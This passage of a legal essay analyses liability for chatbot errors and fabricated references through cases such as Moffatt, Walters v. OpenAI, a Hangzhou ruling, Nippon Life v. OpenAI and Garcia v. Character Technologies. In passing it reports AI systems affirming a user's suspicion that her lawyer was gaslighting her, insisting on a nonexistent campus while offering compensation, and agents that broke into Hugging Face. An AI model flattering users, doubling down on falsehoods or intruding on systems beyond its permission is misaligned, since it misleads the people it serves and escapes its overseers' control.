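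DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) suggests that *Moffatt* and the Hamm ruling may show courts "effectively holding companies strictly liable" for their website chatbots. That describes the result in *Moffatt* well, since Rivers required little proof of carelessness. But one small-claims decision and one judgment open to appeal are weak evidence of a trend.

As of June 2026, DLA Piper had found no similar American decision. Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha (2026), in *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability*, found no reported South African decision either, but thought courts there might well adopt the tribunal's reasoning. In California, a 2025 law, AB 316, bars the defence that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, though defendants can still argue about causation, foreseeability and comparative fault.

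### When reliance stops being reasonable

A warning can defeat a claim, as the bank's did in *Hedley Byrne*. Ireland's Supreme Court similarly held in 2017, by three judges to two, that a property buyer bears the risk of wrong information unless the seller has clearly taken responsibility for its accuracy. Courts in the American case *Walters v. OpenAI* and in Hangzhou, China, also considered warnings, but in claims against developers.

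The public's general awareness that AI makes mistakes is a weaker defence. Aesthetify argued that consumers know they must check a chatbot's answers. The Hamm court disagreed, saying that many people trust computer-generated answers because they think machines make fewer errors than humans. It added that the company would hardly have installed the chatbot if it had expected customers to distrust it. A notice beside each answer saying that only the returns page states the refund rules should therefore count for much more than a line in the website's terms. Contract law determines whether a shop can exclude its liability altogether.

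Moffatt's claim succeeded even though the chatbot's answer linked to a page that contradicted it, and the tribunal didn't say whether Moffatt had opened the link. A customer who has read both versions has a weaker claim, because they know that one must be wrong and can ask which. But courts should not assume that customers open every link, since the participants in Ding and colleagues' experiment rarely did.

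Expertise also matters. A travel agent who books bereavement fares every week should notice an unusual rule that a grieving passenger would not.

If a customer coaxes a chatbot into offering a new car for one dollar, the customer cannot reasonably rely on the offer, because no one would believe it. Cases where the price is good but believable are harder. Hughes (2026), in *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It*, reported on a car dealer that withdrew its chatbot's offer because it was too generous. If an ordinary customer could have taken the offer seriously, a business should not escape liability merely because it regrets the price. The Hamm court left open whether a business is responsible for false answers that a user provokes with leading questions.

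### The shop's chatbot and the $600 refund

In the second test case, the shop should bear the loss. It was selling to this customer, it knew its own refund policy, and it offered the chatbot as a place to ask. The customer had no reason to doubt an ordinary refund rule. If the shop proves that it tested the chatbot carefully, the negligence claim may fail, and the customer would do better with a contract or consumer-protection claim.

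The amount depends on whether the customer keeps the goods. Suppose the customer paid $600 for goods now worth $350, and would not have bought them without the invented rule. A customer who keeps them has lost $250. If a court undoes the sale, the customer returns the goods and gets back the full $600. The small sum need not prevent a claim, since Moffatt recovered a similar amount without a lawyer.

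### The same rule from a general assistant

Suppose instead the customer asks a general assistant, such as ChatGPT, which invents the same refund rule. The shop made no statement and had no control over the answer, so it owes nothing for the error. The customer would have to sue the developer, which is much harder.

The developer's assistant answers almost anyone about almost anything, which raises Cardozo's worry about unlimited claims. American law has long protected publishers for this reason. The business law scholar Ballam traces this protection to *Jaillet v. Cashman*, a New York case in which an investor failed to recover from Dow Jones over an incorrect news report. A developer can also argue that it has no special knowledge of the shop's policy and that the customer could have checked the shop's website.

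The comparison with a newspaper is imperfect, though, because an assistant writes its answer for one person, who may have typed in the shop, the product and the price. The developer's system then holds details about the transaction that KPMG never had in *Nycal*. But the court in *Nycal* required actual knowledge, and no employee of the developer normally reads the conversation. The English test is broader because it also covers what the adviser ought to have known.

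Under present law, the customer would probably bear the $600 loss. Users already bear some losses from AI advice. Information Age's *AI advice leaves worker $1,230 poorer* (2026) describes a worker whose hopeless legal case became costly because of faulty guidance.

The shop's position would change if it sent customers with questions about returns to the general assistant. A customer could then argue that the shop had adopted the assistant's answers as its own. The shop could reply that, unlike Aesthetify, it had no way to add an instruction or a filter. However, it did choose where to send its customers.

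## The developer's carelessness, and what warnings change

A user misled by a general assistant can usually sue only the developer, and the natural claim is negligence. The user must show that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it took less care than a reasonable developer would, and that this caused a loss the law compensates. The best-known cases against developers are only partly relevant to that claim. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, the claimant was a man whom ChatGPT had described falsely. In a case from Hangzhou, the claimant had used the assistant but suffered no loss from it. In *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, the claimant is the opponent of a ChatGPT user.

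### Whether the developer owes users any care

A developer can't defend itself against a claim for physical harm by saying that it never dealt with the user individually. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), New York's highest court let a driver sue the maker of a car with a faulty wheel, although he had bought the car from a dealer. *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932) established a similar duty in Britain, in a case about a bottle of ginger beer said to contain a snail. A developer is closer to its users than Buick was to its drivers, because its system writes each answer in response to the user's own words.

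The harder problem is that an assistant supplies words, and courts have been reluctant to hold publishers liable for inaccurate text. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people ate wild mushrooms after consulting a mushroom encyclopedia and became so ill that they needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit federal appeals court held that the publisher had no duty to investigate the book's accuracy. But Putnam had neither written nor edited the book, whereas an assistant's answer has no separate author for the reader to sue instead. A Munich court has already treated a search engine's AI overviews as the operator's own content.

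Another American rule, Section 311 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, fits the injured user better. Under it, anyone who carelessly gives false information can be liable to a person who reasonably acts on it and is physically hurt, even if the speaker did not know of a particular transaction. A patient harmed by a false dose therefore has a plausible argument that the developer owed a duty. A user who loses only money must rely on the much narrower rules on careless statements, which usually protect a limited group that the speaker had in mind.

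English law may reach similar results without new legislation. In January 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, published a draft statement on liability for AI harms. The draft takes the position that an AI system is not a legal person, so responsibility must rest with people or companies. It applies existing negligence law and considers false statements by chatbots. The taskforce's statements do not bind courts, but English judges have relied on its earlier statement about cryptocurrency.

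### What reasonable care means when some errors will remain

Developers can't yet remove every invented reference, and negligence law only requires them to take precautions that are worthwhile. The American judge Learned Hand expressed this test as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A defendant is careless if the burden of a precaution (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L), or B < P × L.

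Suppose one in 200 of an assistant's legal answers cites an invented case, and one in 50 of the answers with an invented case leads to a loss averaging $5,000. The expected loss is then 50 cents per answer. An automatic lookup that costs one cent and catches 90% of the inventions saves 45 cents, so a developer that leaves it out is careless. Paying a lawyer $20 to read each answer would save at most 50 cents, so reasonable care does not require it. If a better model invents a case in only one answer in 20,000, the expected loss falls to half a cent. The lookup then costs more than it saves, so leaving it out is not careless.

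These figures are made up, and nobody has published the real ones for any assistant. But the formula shows why fabricated references are a better basis for a negligence claim than most false answers. Tests by Rao and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues showed that an automatic lookup works well against fabricated references, so a claimant can name the precaution the developer left out and produce evidence that it works.

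If a developer's competitors do no better, that is good evidence of reasonable care, but it is not conclusive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand held the owner of two tugs responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios then, but Hand reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a cheap and useful device.

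### *Walters v. OpenAI*

The claimant in *Walters* offered no evidence of this sort. The case began when the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group on whose board he sat. According to the technology lawyer Dori, ChatGPT replied that it could not open the link he supplied and that the complaint was too recent for its training data. After several more attempts, it nevertheless produced a summary, which accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzling the foundation's money. ChatGPT had invented the accusation, but because the lawsuit was real, this was a misrepresented source rather than a fabricated reference. Riehl was suspicious, and within 90 minutes he knew that the accusation was false.

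Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. On 19 May 2025, a Georgia trial court dismissed the case before trial, giving three grounds, each of which was enough on its own.

The court held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as a statement of fact. ChatGPT had responded that it could not read the document, OpenAI had displayed general warnings about errors, and Riehl knew from experience that the assistant sometimes invented things. The court also cited expert evidence that his prompts and disregard of the warnings had contributed to the false answer.

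Walters did not show that OpenAI was at fault. He produced no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in its position would have done, and argued instead that releasing ChatGPT at all was negligent because OpenAI knew it would invent facts. The judge rejected this argument because it would make OpenAI liable for every mistake "no matter the care it took" (order quoted in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog). Walters was also a public figure, so he had to prove that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. He did not challenge testimony from OpenAI's expert that the company had made leading efforts to reduce errors.

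Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual loss and was not claiming any. He could not get punitive damages either, because he had not first asked OpenAI for a retraction, as Georgia law required.

The court was right that knowing about a risk does not prove carelessness, since every car maker knows that some of its customers will crash. But knowledge still matters under Hand's formula, because a developer that has measured how often its model invents sources can work out which precautions are worth their cost. Walters lost on this ground for lack of evidence. The next claimant could supply it, though that may be expensive. According to Eric Goldman's blog, disputes about industry standards need costly proof, and a company as large as OpenAI largely sets the standard a court would judge it by. Smaller developers may find that standard hard to meet.

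*Walters* applies to misled users only by analogy. Defamation law compensates the person a statement describes, so the claim depends on how a reader understood the statement. Riehl's disbelief defeated Walters's claim because a reader who does not believe an accusation thinks no worse of the person accused. A misled user's claim would rest on the user's own reliance. Disbelief would defeat that claim too, but a patient who trusted an invented study believed it. The patient would not have to prove the higher degree of fault required of public figures, and could point to a real loss.

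### The campus in Hangzhou

The Hangzhou Internet Court, which specialises in online disputes, ruled on a user's claim over false information from an AI assistant. In June 2025 a man in China asked a general-purpose assistant about a university, and it described a campus that did not exist. He objected, but the assistant insisted that the campus was real. When he produced proof, it replied that it would pay him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if it was wrong, and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court, according to Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors*. He sued there for 9,999 yuan, arguing that the false information had misled him and that the assistant's promise bound the developer.

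The court dismissed the claim in December 2025. Liang, a director at the law firm Gowling WLG, dates the dismissal to January 2026, but CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026) cites a court notice published on 29 December 2025, which announced that the judgment had already taken effect. Neither side had appealed. The full judgment was still not public in February 2026, so outsiders know the reasoning through the court's notice and lawyers' summaries. The summaries disagree about what the assistant got wrong. Liang says that it gave a wrong address for a campus, not that it invented a campus.

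#### The promise of 100,000 yuan

The judges held that the assistant could not make a binding promise of its own because Chinese law does not recognise AI as a legal person. They also held that the promise did not bind the company, because the assistant was not its agent, representative or messenger and nothing suggested that the company had programmed it to offer compensation. The court added that the user could not reasonably rely on a randomly generated statement as a commitment by the company.

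Air Canada's liability for its chatbot's answer is consistent with this. The airline had put the chatbot on its own website to answer questions about its fares, so a customer could reasonably take the answer as the airline's. A general assistant answers questions about everything, and few people would expect a company to offer 100,000 yuan through it in the middle of an argument. If a developer's customer-service chatbot invented a refund rule for the developer's own subscription, the case would be much closer to Air Canada's.

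#### Fault instead of strict liability

The court treated the assistant as a service, so China's strict liability rules for products did not apply. It reasoned that generated answers have no stable quality standard that someone could inspect, that generating them is not generally a high-risk activity, and that developers have limited control over the answers. It also thought strict liability would discourage innovation.

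The argument about inspection is weaker for references than for other content, because anyone with the right list can check whether a campus, study or court case exists. Researchers now publish fabrication rates for dozens of models. The argument about innovation is one of policy, and another country could weigh it differently.

#### The test of care

The provider's strictest duty was to review illegal and harmful content. For merely inaccurate content, Chinese rules require providers to take effective measures to improve accuracy, but not to guarantee a correct answer. The court thought it technically unrealistic to expect a company to check every answer on every subject.

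CTILS reports that the provider also had to tell users about the assistant's limits through conspicuous notices that the content came from AI and might be wrong. For professional questions that affect someone's safety or property, the provider had to give a prominent warning at a suitable moment. The defendant had put notices on its welcome page, in its user agreement and in the interface, and the court found these sufficient for a question about a university.

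Finally, the provider had to use the industry's standard technical measures and be about as reliable as the market average. The court accepted evidence that the defendant had done so and had completed the security assessments China requires. Liang lists retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents before answering, among the safeguards that have helped Chinese developers defend against claims. Services in healthcare, counselling or emotional companionship must meet a higher standard.

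The market-average test is easy to apply, but it has the weakness Hand identified in *The T.J. Hooper*. If every developer skips a simple lookup, each is average and passes the test. The test may also become more demanding over time, since the court said the duty should adjust as the technology develops.

The user also failed to show a loss, because the false answer had not affected any later decision. A student who had paid a deposit on a room near the invented campus would have had a stronger case, but would still have had to prove fault. The ruling came from one Chinese trial court and does not bind judges elsewhere.

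### How much protection a warning gives

A warning can help a developer in two ways. It is evidence of care, as in Hangzhou, and it makes a user's trust in a false answer less reasonable, as in *Walters*. A warning nobody notices may still be weak evidence of care, but it should not make a user's trust any less reasonable.

The wording of a warning also matters. A line under every answer saying that the assistant can make mistakes does not show which answer is wrong or how likely an error is. A patient reading it would be unlikely to guess that the 2026 models in Topaz and colleagues' test answered about a third of requests for a medical reference with a non-existent paper. Riehl, by contrast, was warned that ChatGPT could not open the document he wanted summarised, which gave him a specific reason not to trust that answer.

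The most useful warning would be a note beside the reference that the assistant had looked for the source and failed to find it. A developer has to run a lookup to give this warning, and could then often remove the reference instead. A general warning is therefore a poor excuse for omitting the lookup. Warnings cost almost nothing, so reasonable care normally requires them, but a lookup is still worth running because it is also cheap and works better.

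If general warnings always defeated claims, users could never recover damages, because every large developer displays such warnings. The same point has been made about defamation on Eric Goldman's blog. There are reasons to think courts will not go that far. Tedone argues on the media-law blog Inforrm that as assistants become more accurate and familiar, people are more likely to take their answers as fact, whatever the small print says. In the Aesthetify case, the Hamm court already thought that consumers tend to trust machines. Under the European Union's product liability rules, a warning does not excuse an otherwise defective product.

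A developer's own marketing can weaken its warnings. ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license* reports that OpenAI's usage policies prohibit using ChatGPT for legal or medical advice unless a licensed professional is involved. RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit* reports that OpenAI has described ChatGPT in court as "a helpful tool and research aid that advances access to justice". The people whose access improves are those who represent themselves, but the policy excludes them because they have no licensed professional. A court could fairly ask which message a typical user would have received.

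### *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*

OpenAI made that argument about access to justice in reply to a lawsuit that Nippon Life, an American insurer, filed in a federal court in Illinois on 4 March 2026. The facts below are allegations from the insurer's complaint (Nippon Life, 2026).

Graciela Dela Torre had sued the insurer over disability benefits and settled in January 2024, giving up all further claims. A year later she wanted to reopen the case, and her lawyer explained that she could not. She uploaded his letter to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her. ChatGPT agreed that he was. She dismissed her lawyers and used ChatGPT to draft a motion to reopen the case, which the court denied in February 2025.

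According to the complaint, Dela Torre filed 21 motions, a subpoena and eight notices in the first case after the motion to reopen. In a second lawsuit, to which she added the insurer as a defendant, she allegedly filed 44 motions and similar papers and 14 requests for the court to accept facts without proof. Nippon Life is seeking $300,000 for its costs, $10 million in punitive damages and an order to stop OpenAI practising law in Illinois.

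It makes three claims:

- Interference with a contract: OpenAI knew of the settlement and intentionally induced Dela Torre to break it.
- Abuse of process: Dela Torre used court procedures to harass the insurer, and OpenAI helped.
- Unlicensed practice of law: OpenAI gave legal advice and drafted court papers through ChatGPT without a licence.

None of these is a negligence claim. Nippon Life therefore avoids the rules against recovering pure economic loss for carelessness, but it must address what OpenAI knew and intended. It argues in its complaint that OpenAI knew of the settlement because Dela Torre described it to ChatGPT. It also alleges that OpenAI designed the assistant to keep users engaged, and that this gave OpenAI a reason to encourage her.

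#### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI asked the court in May 2026 to dismiss the case. RTÉ reports that the company said ChatGPT "is not a person" and has no legal knowledge or skill. OpenAI argued that Dela Torre had a right to represent herself and to use a tool, and that she was responsible for her own arguments. It added that a system which predicts words cannot have the knowledge or intent that the interference and abuse of process claims require.

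Nippon Life answered that the defendant is OpenAI, not ChatGPT, and that OpenAI expressed its intent through the way it trained the model. It also alleged that OpenAI knew about Dela Torre's conversations because it monitored chats. Nippon Life later pointed the judge to OpenAI's account of how its agents broke into the platform Hugging Face. In that account, OpenAI described the agents as "hyperfocused" on a goal. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, sees a contradiction between that language and OpenAI's description of ChatGPT as a predictor of words.

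The contradiction may matter less than it seems, because a company can describe an agent as pursuing a goal even if none of its staff knew of one woman's settlement. The complaint cites *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), about a program that played the game World of Warcraft automatically in breach of the game's terms. The program's maker designed it for that use, whereas ChatGPT has many uses that break no contract. Even so, the appeals court did not find the maker liable for interference but sent that question to trial. Nippon Life would have a stronger case if it had evidence that OpenAI staff or systems had flagged these conversations and let them continue.

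The licensing claim does not depend on intent in the same way. Kalish argues that a friend without a licence who gave the same help would clearly have broken the law. *GPT, Esquire* (Pierga, 2026) likewise concludes that a person who gave Dela Torre such specific advice would probably have been practising law, but notes that courts have not said whether this reasoning extends to software. Illinois also has a 1917 law that bans corporations from practising law, which seems a closer fit, but Nippon Life did not rely on it.

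The judge had not ruled when Kalish wrote on 9 October 2026, and no decision had been reported by early December.

#### The invented case in the complaint

Fabricated references play a small part in the lawsuit. The complaint's 127 paragraphs identify only one, *Carr v. Gateway*, a supposed 2013 decision by a federal court in South Carolina that Dela Torre cited in a dispute about arbitration. The volume and page she gave lead to employment cases from Tennessee. When someone asked ChatGPT whether it knew *Carr v. Gateway*, it supplied the same citation and year. The name belongs to a real case about arbitration, which the Illinois Supreme Court decided in 2011, so a search for the name alone could have reassured her.

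This single citation cannot have caused much of the $300,000 expense, because the insurer spent the money answering a large number of filings and would have had to answer nearly all of them even if every citation had been genuine. If Nippon Life won, we would learn more about whether developers may offer legal help than about who pays for an invented case.

Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* proposes a theory closer to carelessness, arguing that OpenAI was at fault for building a system that doesn't automatically refuse when a request moves from legal information to legal advice. Such a refusal might have spared Nippon Life its costs. But it would also deny help to people who cannot afford a lawyer, and it would not stop an assistant from inventing a case in answer to a general question about the law. Looking up references is a better safeguard against fabrication and withholds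 less help from users.

The complaint also relies on OpenAI's change to its terms on 29 October 2025 to prohibit tailored legal advice. Nippon Life says this shows that OpenAI could have acted sooner. The change is doubtful evidence of fault, because American federal courts generally do not let claimants use precautions taken after the harm to prove negligence. A ban in the terms also does not stop the model from answering.

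### When the user's own decision comes before the loss

In all these disputes, a person read the answer and decided what to do with it. OpenAI relies on this in *Nippon Life*, and any developer can make the same argument. The law deals with that argument in two steps.

The claimant must first show that the loss would not have happened without the defendant's carelessness. Nippon Life says Dela Torre, who has no legal training and reports injuries to her hands and elbows, could not have filed so much without ChatGPT. That may well be true, but it shows only that the tool made a difference, not that reasonable care by the developer would have prevented the loss. If the missing precaution was a check on citations, Nippon Life would have to identify the costs the check would have saved.

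The court then asks whether the user's decision was so independent or unreasonable that the developer should not be liable for the resulting harm. The user's decision, which lawyers call an intervening act, does not automatically relieve the developer of liability, since information almost never hurts anyone until somebody acts on it. Under the general rule in section 449 of the Restatement (Second), another person's act does not excuse the defendant if the likelihood of that act is what made the defendant's conduct careless.

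Two British cases show when a claimant's own conduct ends the defendant's liability for a further injury and when it only reduces the damages. In *McKew v Holland* (1969), a man whose leg sometimes gave way after an accident at work went down a steep staircase without a handrail or help, and broke his ankle. The House of Lords held that he had behaved so unreasonably that his employers did not have to pay for the second injury. In *Spencer v Wincanton* (2009), a man who had lost a leg because of his employer's negligence fell at a petrol station while walking without his artificial leg or sticks. The Court of Appeal kept the employer liable but upheld a one-third reduction in damages for his carelessness.

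Most people who act on a fabricated reference look more like Spencer than McKew. They take an ordinary risk without enough thought, and courts can reduce their award to reflect that. But if a user discovers the truth and carries on, the loss after that point is largely his own doing. One of the lawyers in *Mata* carried on after searching for an invented decision and failing to find it.

The Seventh Circuit, whose decisions bind the court hearing *Nippon Life*, has said that people without lawyers must still "shoulder responsibility" for accurate filings, as Pierga reports. Like lawyers' duty to check, that responsibility does not absolve the developer. The thousands of rulings on invented citations make a lawyer's failure to check less excusable, but they also make that failure easier for a developer to foresee.

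### The patient's $40,000

In the third test case, a patient takes a harmful dose that an assistant supported with an invented study, and has hospital costs of $40,000. The harm is physical, so the patient has a good argument that the developer owed a duty of care. The developer also had reason to know of the danger, since measurements of invented medical references are public. If the developer let the assistant support a dose with a study nobody had looked up, it would struggle to show reasonable care. The Hangzhou court's approach also supports this view, because it required prominent warnings for questions about personal safety.

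Causation is difficult to prove because a check on references would have removed the study, but the assistant might still have recommended the dose. If that missing check is the only carelessness, the patient must persuade the court that they would probably not have taken the dose without the study, perhaps because they would have called a pharmacist. A court should award the full loss if it puts the likelihood of this at 60%, and nothing if it puts it at 40%. The patient would not receive 40% of the loss in the second case, because English law does not generally compensate a lost chance of avoiding injury, although it does compensate a client who loses the chance to win a claim through a lawyer's carelessness.

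The patient would do better to argue that the developer was careless about the dose itself, for example because the assistant could have consulted an official medicines database. The invented study would then help show that the patient's trust in the answer was reasonable. A court could still reduce the award if the patient ignored a clear warning beside the answer. If it put 25% of the fault on the patient, the award in most American states would be $30,000. A standing notice at the bottom of the screen should justify a smaller reduction or none.

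The developer should bear most of this loss if a dose lookup or a check on the study would have prevented it. But the patient may not be able to afford to prove that. *Walters* suggests the patient would need an expert on how reasonable developers work, and the expert's fee could consume much of a $40,000 claim. Cases with larger losses are likely to come first. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a lawsuit over advice that allegedly led the pastor to delay care until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in a lung artery.

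### The opponent's claim against the developer

The claim against the developer is much weaker in the fifth test case. The opponent who spent $30,000 exposing the invented cases a litigant had cited suffered purely economic loss, had no dealings with the developer and never believed the assistant's answer. A negligence claim would probably fail because the developer owed the opponent no duty of care, however easily it could have checked the citations.

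The claims in *Nippon Life* would not help most such opponents either. Interference requires a contract, and an ordinary lawsuit involves no settlement for the litigant to break. Abuse of process requires an improper purpose, which a litigant who believes the invented cases are real doesn't have. That leaves unlicensed practice of law, which depends on state statutes and on whether a court would award damages for violating them. Under present law, sanctions against the person who filed the papers remain the opponent's only realistic way to recover the money.

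## Whether a false answer is a defective product in American law

Because a developer's carelessness can be expensive to prove, an injured user may turn to product liability instead. Under section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, which most American states follow in some form, the seller of a defective product must pay for the injuries it causes even if the seller took all possible care. The user must prove that the assistant is a product, that it was defective, and that the defect caused a kind of harm the rule covers. Most people misled by fabricated references would fail the last requirement because they lost only money.

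### Three kinds of defect

A claimant can allege a manufacturing mistake, an unsafe design or inadequate warnings, according to a 1991 federal appeals decision excerpted in Alexi's *Fane v. Zimmer, Inc.*

A product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from its maker's own design, like a bottle that leaves the factory with a crack. Liability is fully strict, so the maker pays for the harm however well it runs the factory. A court would probably treat an invented case as a matter of design instead, although a user could argue that it is a manufacturing defect because the developer meant the assistant to cite real sources. Nothing went wrong in the making of that user's assistant. Everybody uses the same model, and it occasionally invents references because of how its developer trained it.

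A design defect affects every copy of a product. In many states, the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer. Other courts ask whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after conversations with ChatGPT, rely on this consumer expectations test in their lawsuit against OpenAI, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). An ordinary user probably expects a cited study to exist, and that expectation should grow as fabricated citations become rarer. However, developers can point to years of publicity about fabricated citations, and California courts reserve the test for products whose safety people can judge from everyday experience.

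California has a second test that favours claimants. Once they prove that a product's design caused the injury, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its dangers. This rule comes from *Barker v. Lull* (1978), and a trial judgment reproduced by Casemine applied it to a flight chart. A patient suing there would still need evidence of causation, but the developer would have to justify its design.

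A maker can also be liable for failing to warn of a danger. The claimant must show that a proper warning would have prevented the injury, which is hard for a lawyer who already knew that assistants invent cases.

### A design that looks citations up

The usual test for a design defect requires the claimant to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. For fabricated references, the alternative would be software that looks up each citation in a case-law database or an index of medical papers before showing an answer, and removes or flags any citation without a match. Claimants in design cases often have to pay an engineer to show that their alternative would work, but the published tests of such lookups could spare them much of that cost.

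A developer's best argument against checking citations in a database is that databases omit some real cases. Suppose an assistant gives 10,000 case citations, of which 100 are invented, and the database holds 98% of the real cases. The check would catch all 100 inventions but would also fail to find 198 real cases, so deleting every citation it couldn't find would remove about two real ones for each invented one. Flagging those citations instead would avoid most of this harm, because the user could still look for the source elsewhere. A court is therefore more likely to accept flagging than deletion as the reasonable alternative. Even flagging would do little for sources that no database covers, such as the refund policies of small shops.

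The alternative-design test also limits how strict this form of liability is. Suppose a developer has installed the best available lookup and one invented reference in 5,000 still gets through. The person who receives it has no claim under this test, because no better design existed when the developer supplied the assistant. In design cases, American product law therefore protects users only a little better than negligence law does. To make developers pay for invented references that no reasonable design prevents, a court would have to accept the cracked-bottle argument or find that the answer fell short of what consumers expect.

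### Books and aeronautical charts

Section 402A covers a badly designed assistant only if the assistant counts as a product, and American courts have long refused to treat ideas as products. The leading authority is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the mushroom encyclopedia case, decided by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit. Judge Sneed wrote that a book's paper and print may be a product but the ideas in it are not. He accepted that strict liability can discourage innovation in ordinary goods too, but he found the possible loss of new ideas much more disturbing. Authors who had to pay for every error, however careful they had been, might not write about anything that could hurt a reader.

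The injured readers proposed limiting strict liability to books that give instructions for dangerous activities. Sneed thought nobody could draw that line reliably, because ideas often come with advice about what to do.

They had a stronger argument in cases against Jeppesen, a publisher of aeronautical charts. Four appeals decisions from 1981 to 1985 treated its charts as products. Quimbee's *Aetna Casualty & Surety Co. v. Jeppesen & Co* describes one that arose from a crash on the approach to Las Vegas that killed everyone on board. The trial judge found that the landing chart was defective and was the main cause of the accident, but also found the airline's management partly at fault. In *Brocklesby v. United States*, the strict liability claim went to the jury even though Jeppesen had taken its data from the federal aviation agency, according to the law blog post *Spatial Products* (2008).

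In *Saloomey v. Jeppesen* (1983), the case closest to a fabricated reference, a pilot relied on a landing aid that did not exist. He diverted to the airport at Martinsburg, West Virginia, because his chart showed a full instrument landing system there. The airport had a radio beam to line an aircraft up with the runway but nothing to guide its descent. The plane hit a ridge while correctly lined up, and all three people aboard died, according to LexPlug's *Saloomey v. Jeppesen & Co*.

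Sneed distinguished these cases by comparing a chart to a compass, since both are technical tools. The mushroom encyclopedia was more like a book about how to use a compass. He noted that a compass can be defective because it leads its owner over a cliff, not only because it explodes in the owner's hand. He added that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might also be a product.

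The best argument for treating a citation as a product starts from that remark. A citation, like a chart, should lead its user to a particular place, and anyone can test whether it does. Software generates it on demand. Sneed's worry about authors has little force here, because no author thought of the invented case and the public loses no ideas if an assistant omits it.

On the other side, the harm usually comes from believing the answer a citation supports, such as a dose or a legal argument, and that answer is prose of the kind *Winter* protects. Courts have rejected strict liability claims very similar to the patient's. Sneed cites *Jones v. J.B. Lippincott* (1988), in which a nursing student was hurt after trying a constipation remedy from a nursing textbook, and *Smith v. Linn* (1989), in which a reader died of complications from a diet in a book. Charts also have one narrow technical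 use, while people use a general assistant for everything from poems to tax questions.

The argument for product liability is stronger for the citation than for the rest of the answer. But if a court treated the invented study as a product defect and the harmful dose as an idea, the patient would gain little, because the causation problem would be the same as in a negligence claim.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

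The most important ruling on a chatbot so far instead separates an app's design from the ideas in it. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional characters and celebrities. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's developer, its founders and Google. The defendants argued that the app was a service, which is how the Hangzhou court later classified a general assistant.

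In May 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida (2025) let most of the case continue. Judge Conway drew on *Brookes v. Lyft*, an earlier Florida case in which a person hit by a Lyft driver blamed the app for distracting the driver. That court treated the app as a product because the claim arose from a defect in the app, not from any idea it conveyed. Conway likewise called Character.AI a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

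Garcia's complaints about design included the lack of age checks and tools for reporting problems, the chatbots' human mannerisms, and users' inability to exclude indecent content. Her complaints about content concerned sexual conversations and remarks about suicide. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects.

A person misled by an invented study could use the same distinction, objecting to the assistant's design because it never looked for the study, rather than to the content of its answer. But a claimant can describe almost any harmful sentence as the result of a missing filter, and if courts always accepted that description, *Winter* would protect very little. A citation lookup is easier to defend as a matter of design than most filters, because it tests whether a source exists and works the same way whatever opinion the answer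 expresses.

Conway also allowed a claim for failure to warn. She noted that such a claim fails in Florida if the claimant did not read the warning or already knew of the danger, but she did not require Garcia to show that she had heeded past warnings.

The ruling has limited weight as precedent. Conway had to assume Garcia's allegations were true, and in July 2025 she refused to allow an immediate appeal, as the National Law Review notes. The parties settled in early 2026, so no higher court reviewed her reasoning. She had also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbots' output was speech protected by the First Amendment. The free-speech organisation FIRE objects in its *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* that her analysis of this point was cursory, and that the First Amendment has barred similar claims against other media for decades. A developer could make the same objection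 to liability for false answers, since *Winter* itself relied on First Amendment values.

No court appears to have settled in 2026 whether a false answer is a defective product. In February a San Francisco court grouped twelve lawsuits against OpenAI under the name *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, according to the National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). This only lets the court manage them together. In April a federal judge let a suit over a murder-suicide continue, but the dispute was about a parallel case in state court, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

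Developers still dispute that product liability applies to chatbots. Google argued in May that chatbots' changing outputs are unsuitable for product liability, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). OpenAI has told a Florida federal court that ChatGPT cannot be considered a product, Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports. The European Union's new rules avoid this part of the dispute by expressly defining software as a product.

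### The Stanford argument about *Nippon Life*

Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* presents *Nippon Life* as a case about defective design. In that lawsuit, the insurer sued over filings that a woman drafted with ChatGPT. The paper distinguishes liability for what an assistant said from liability for what its developer permitted it to say. If developers were liable for each output, every conversation could lead to a lawsuit. A ruling about design would apply to all users of a system and give other developers a standard to meet.

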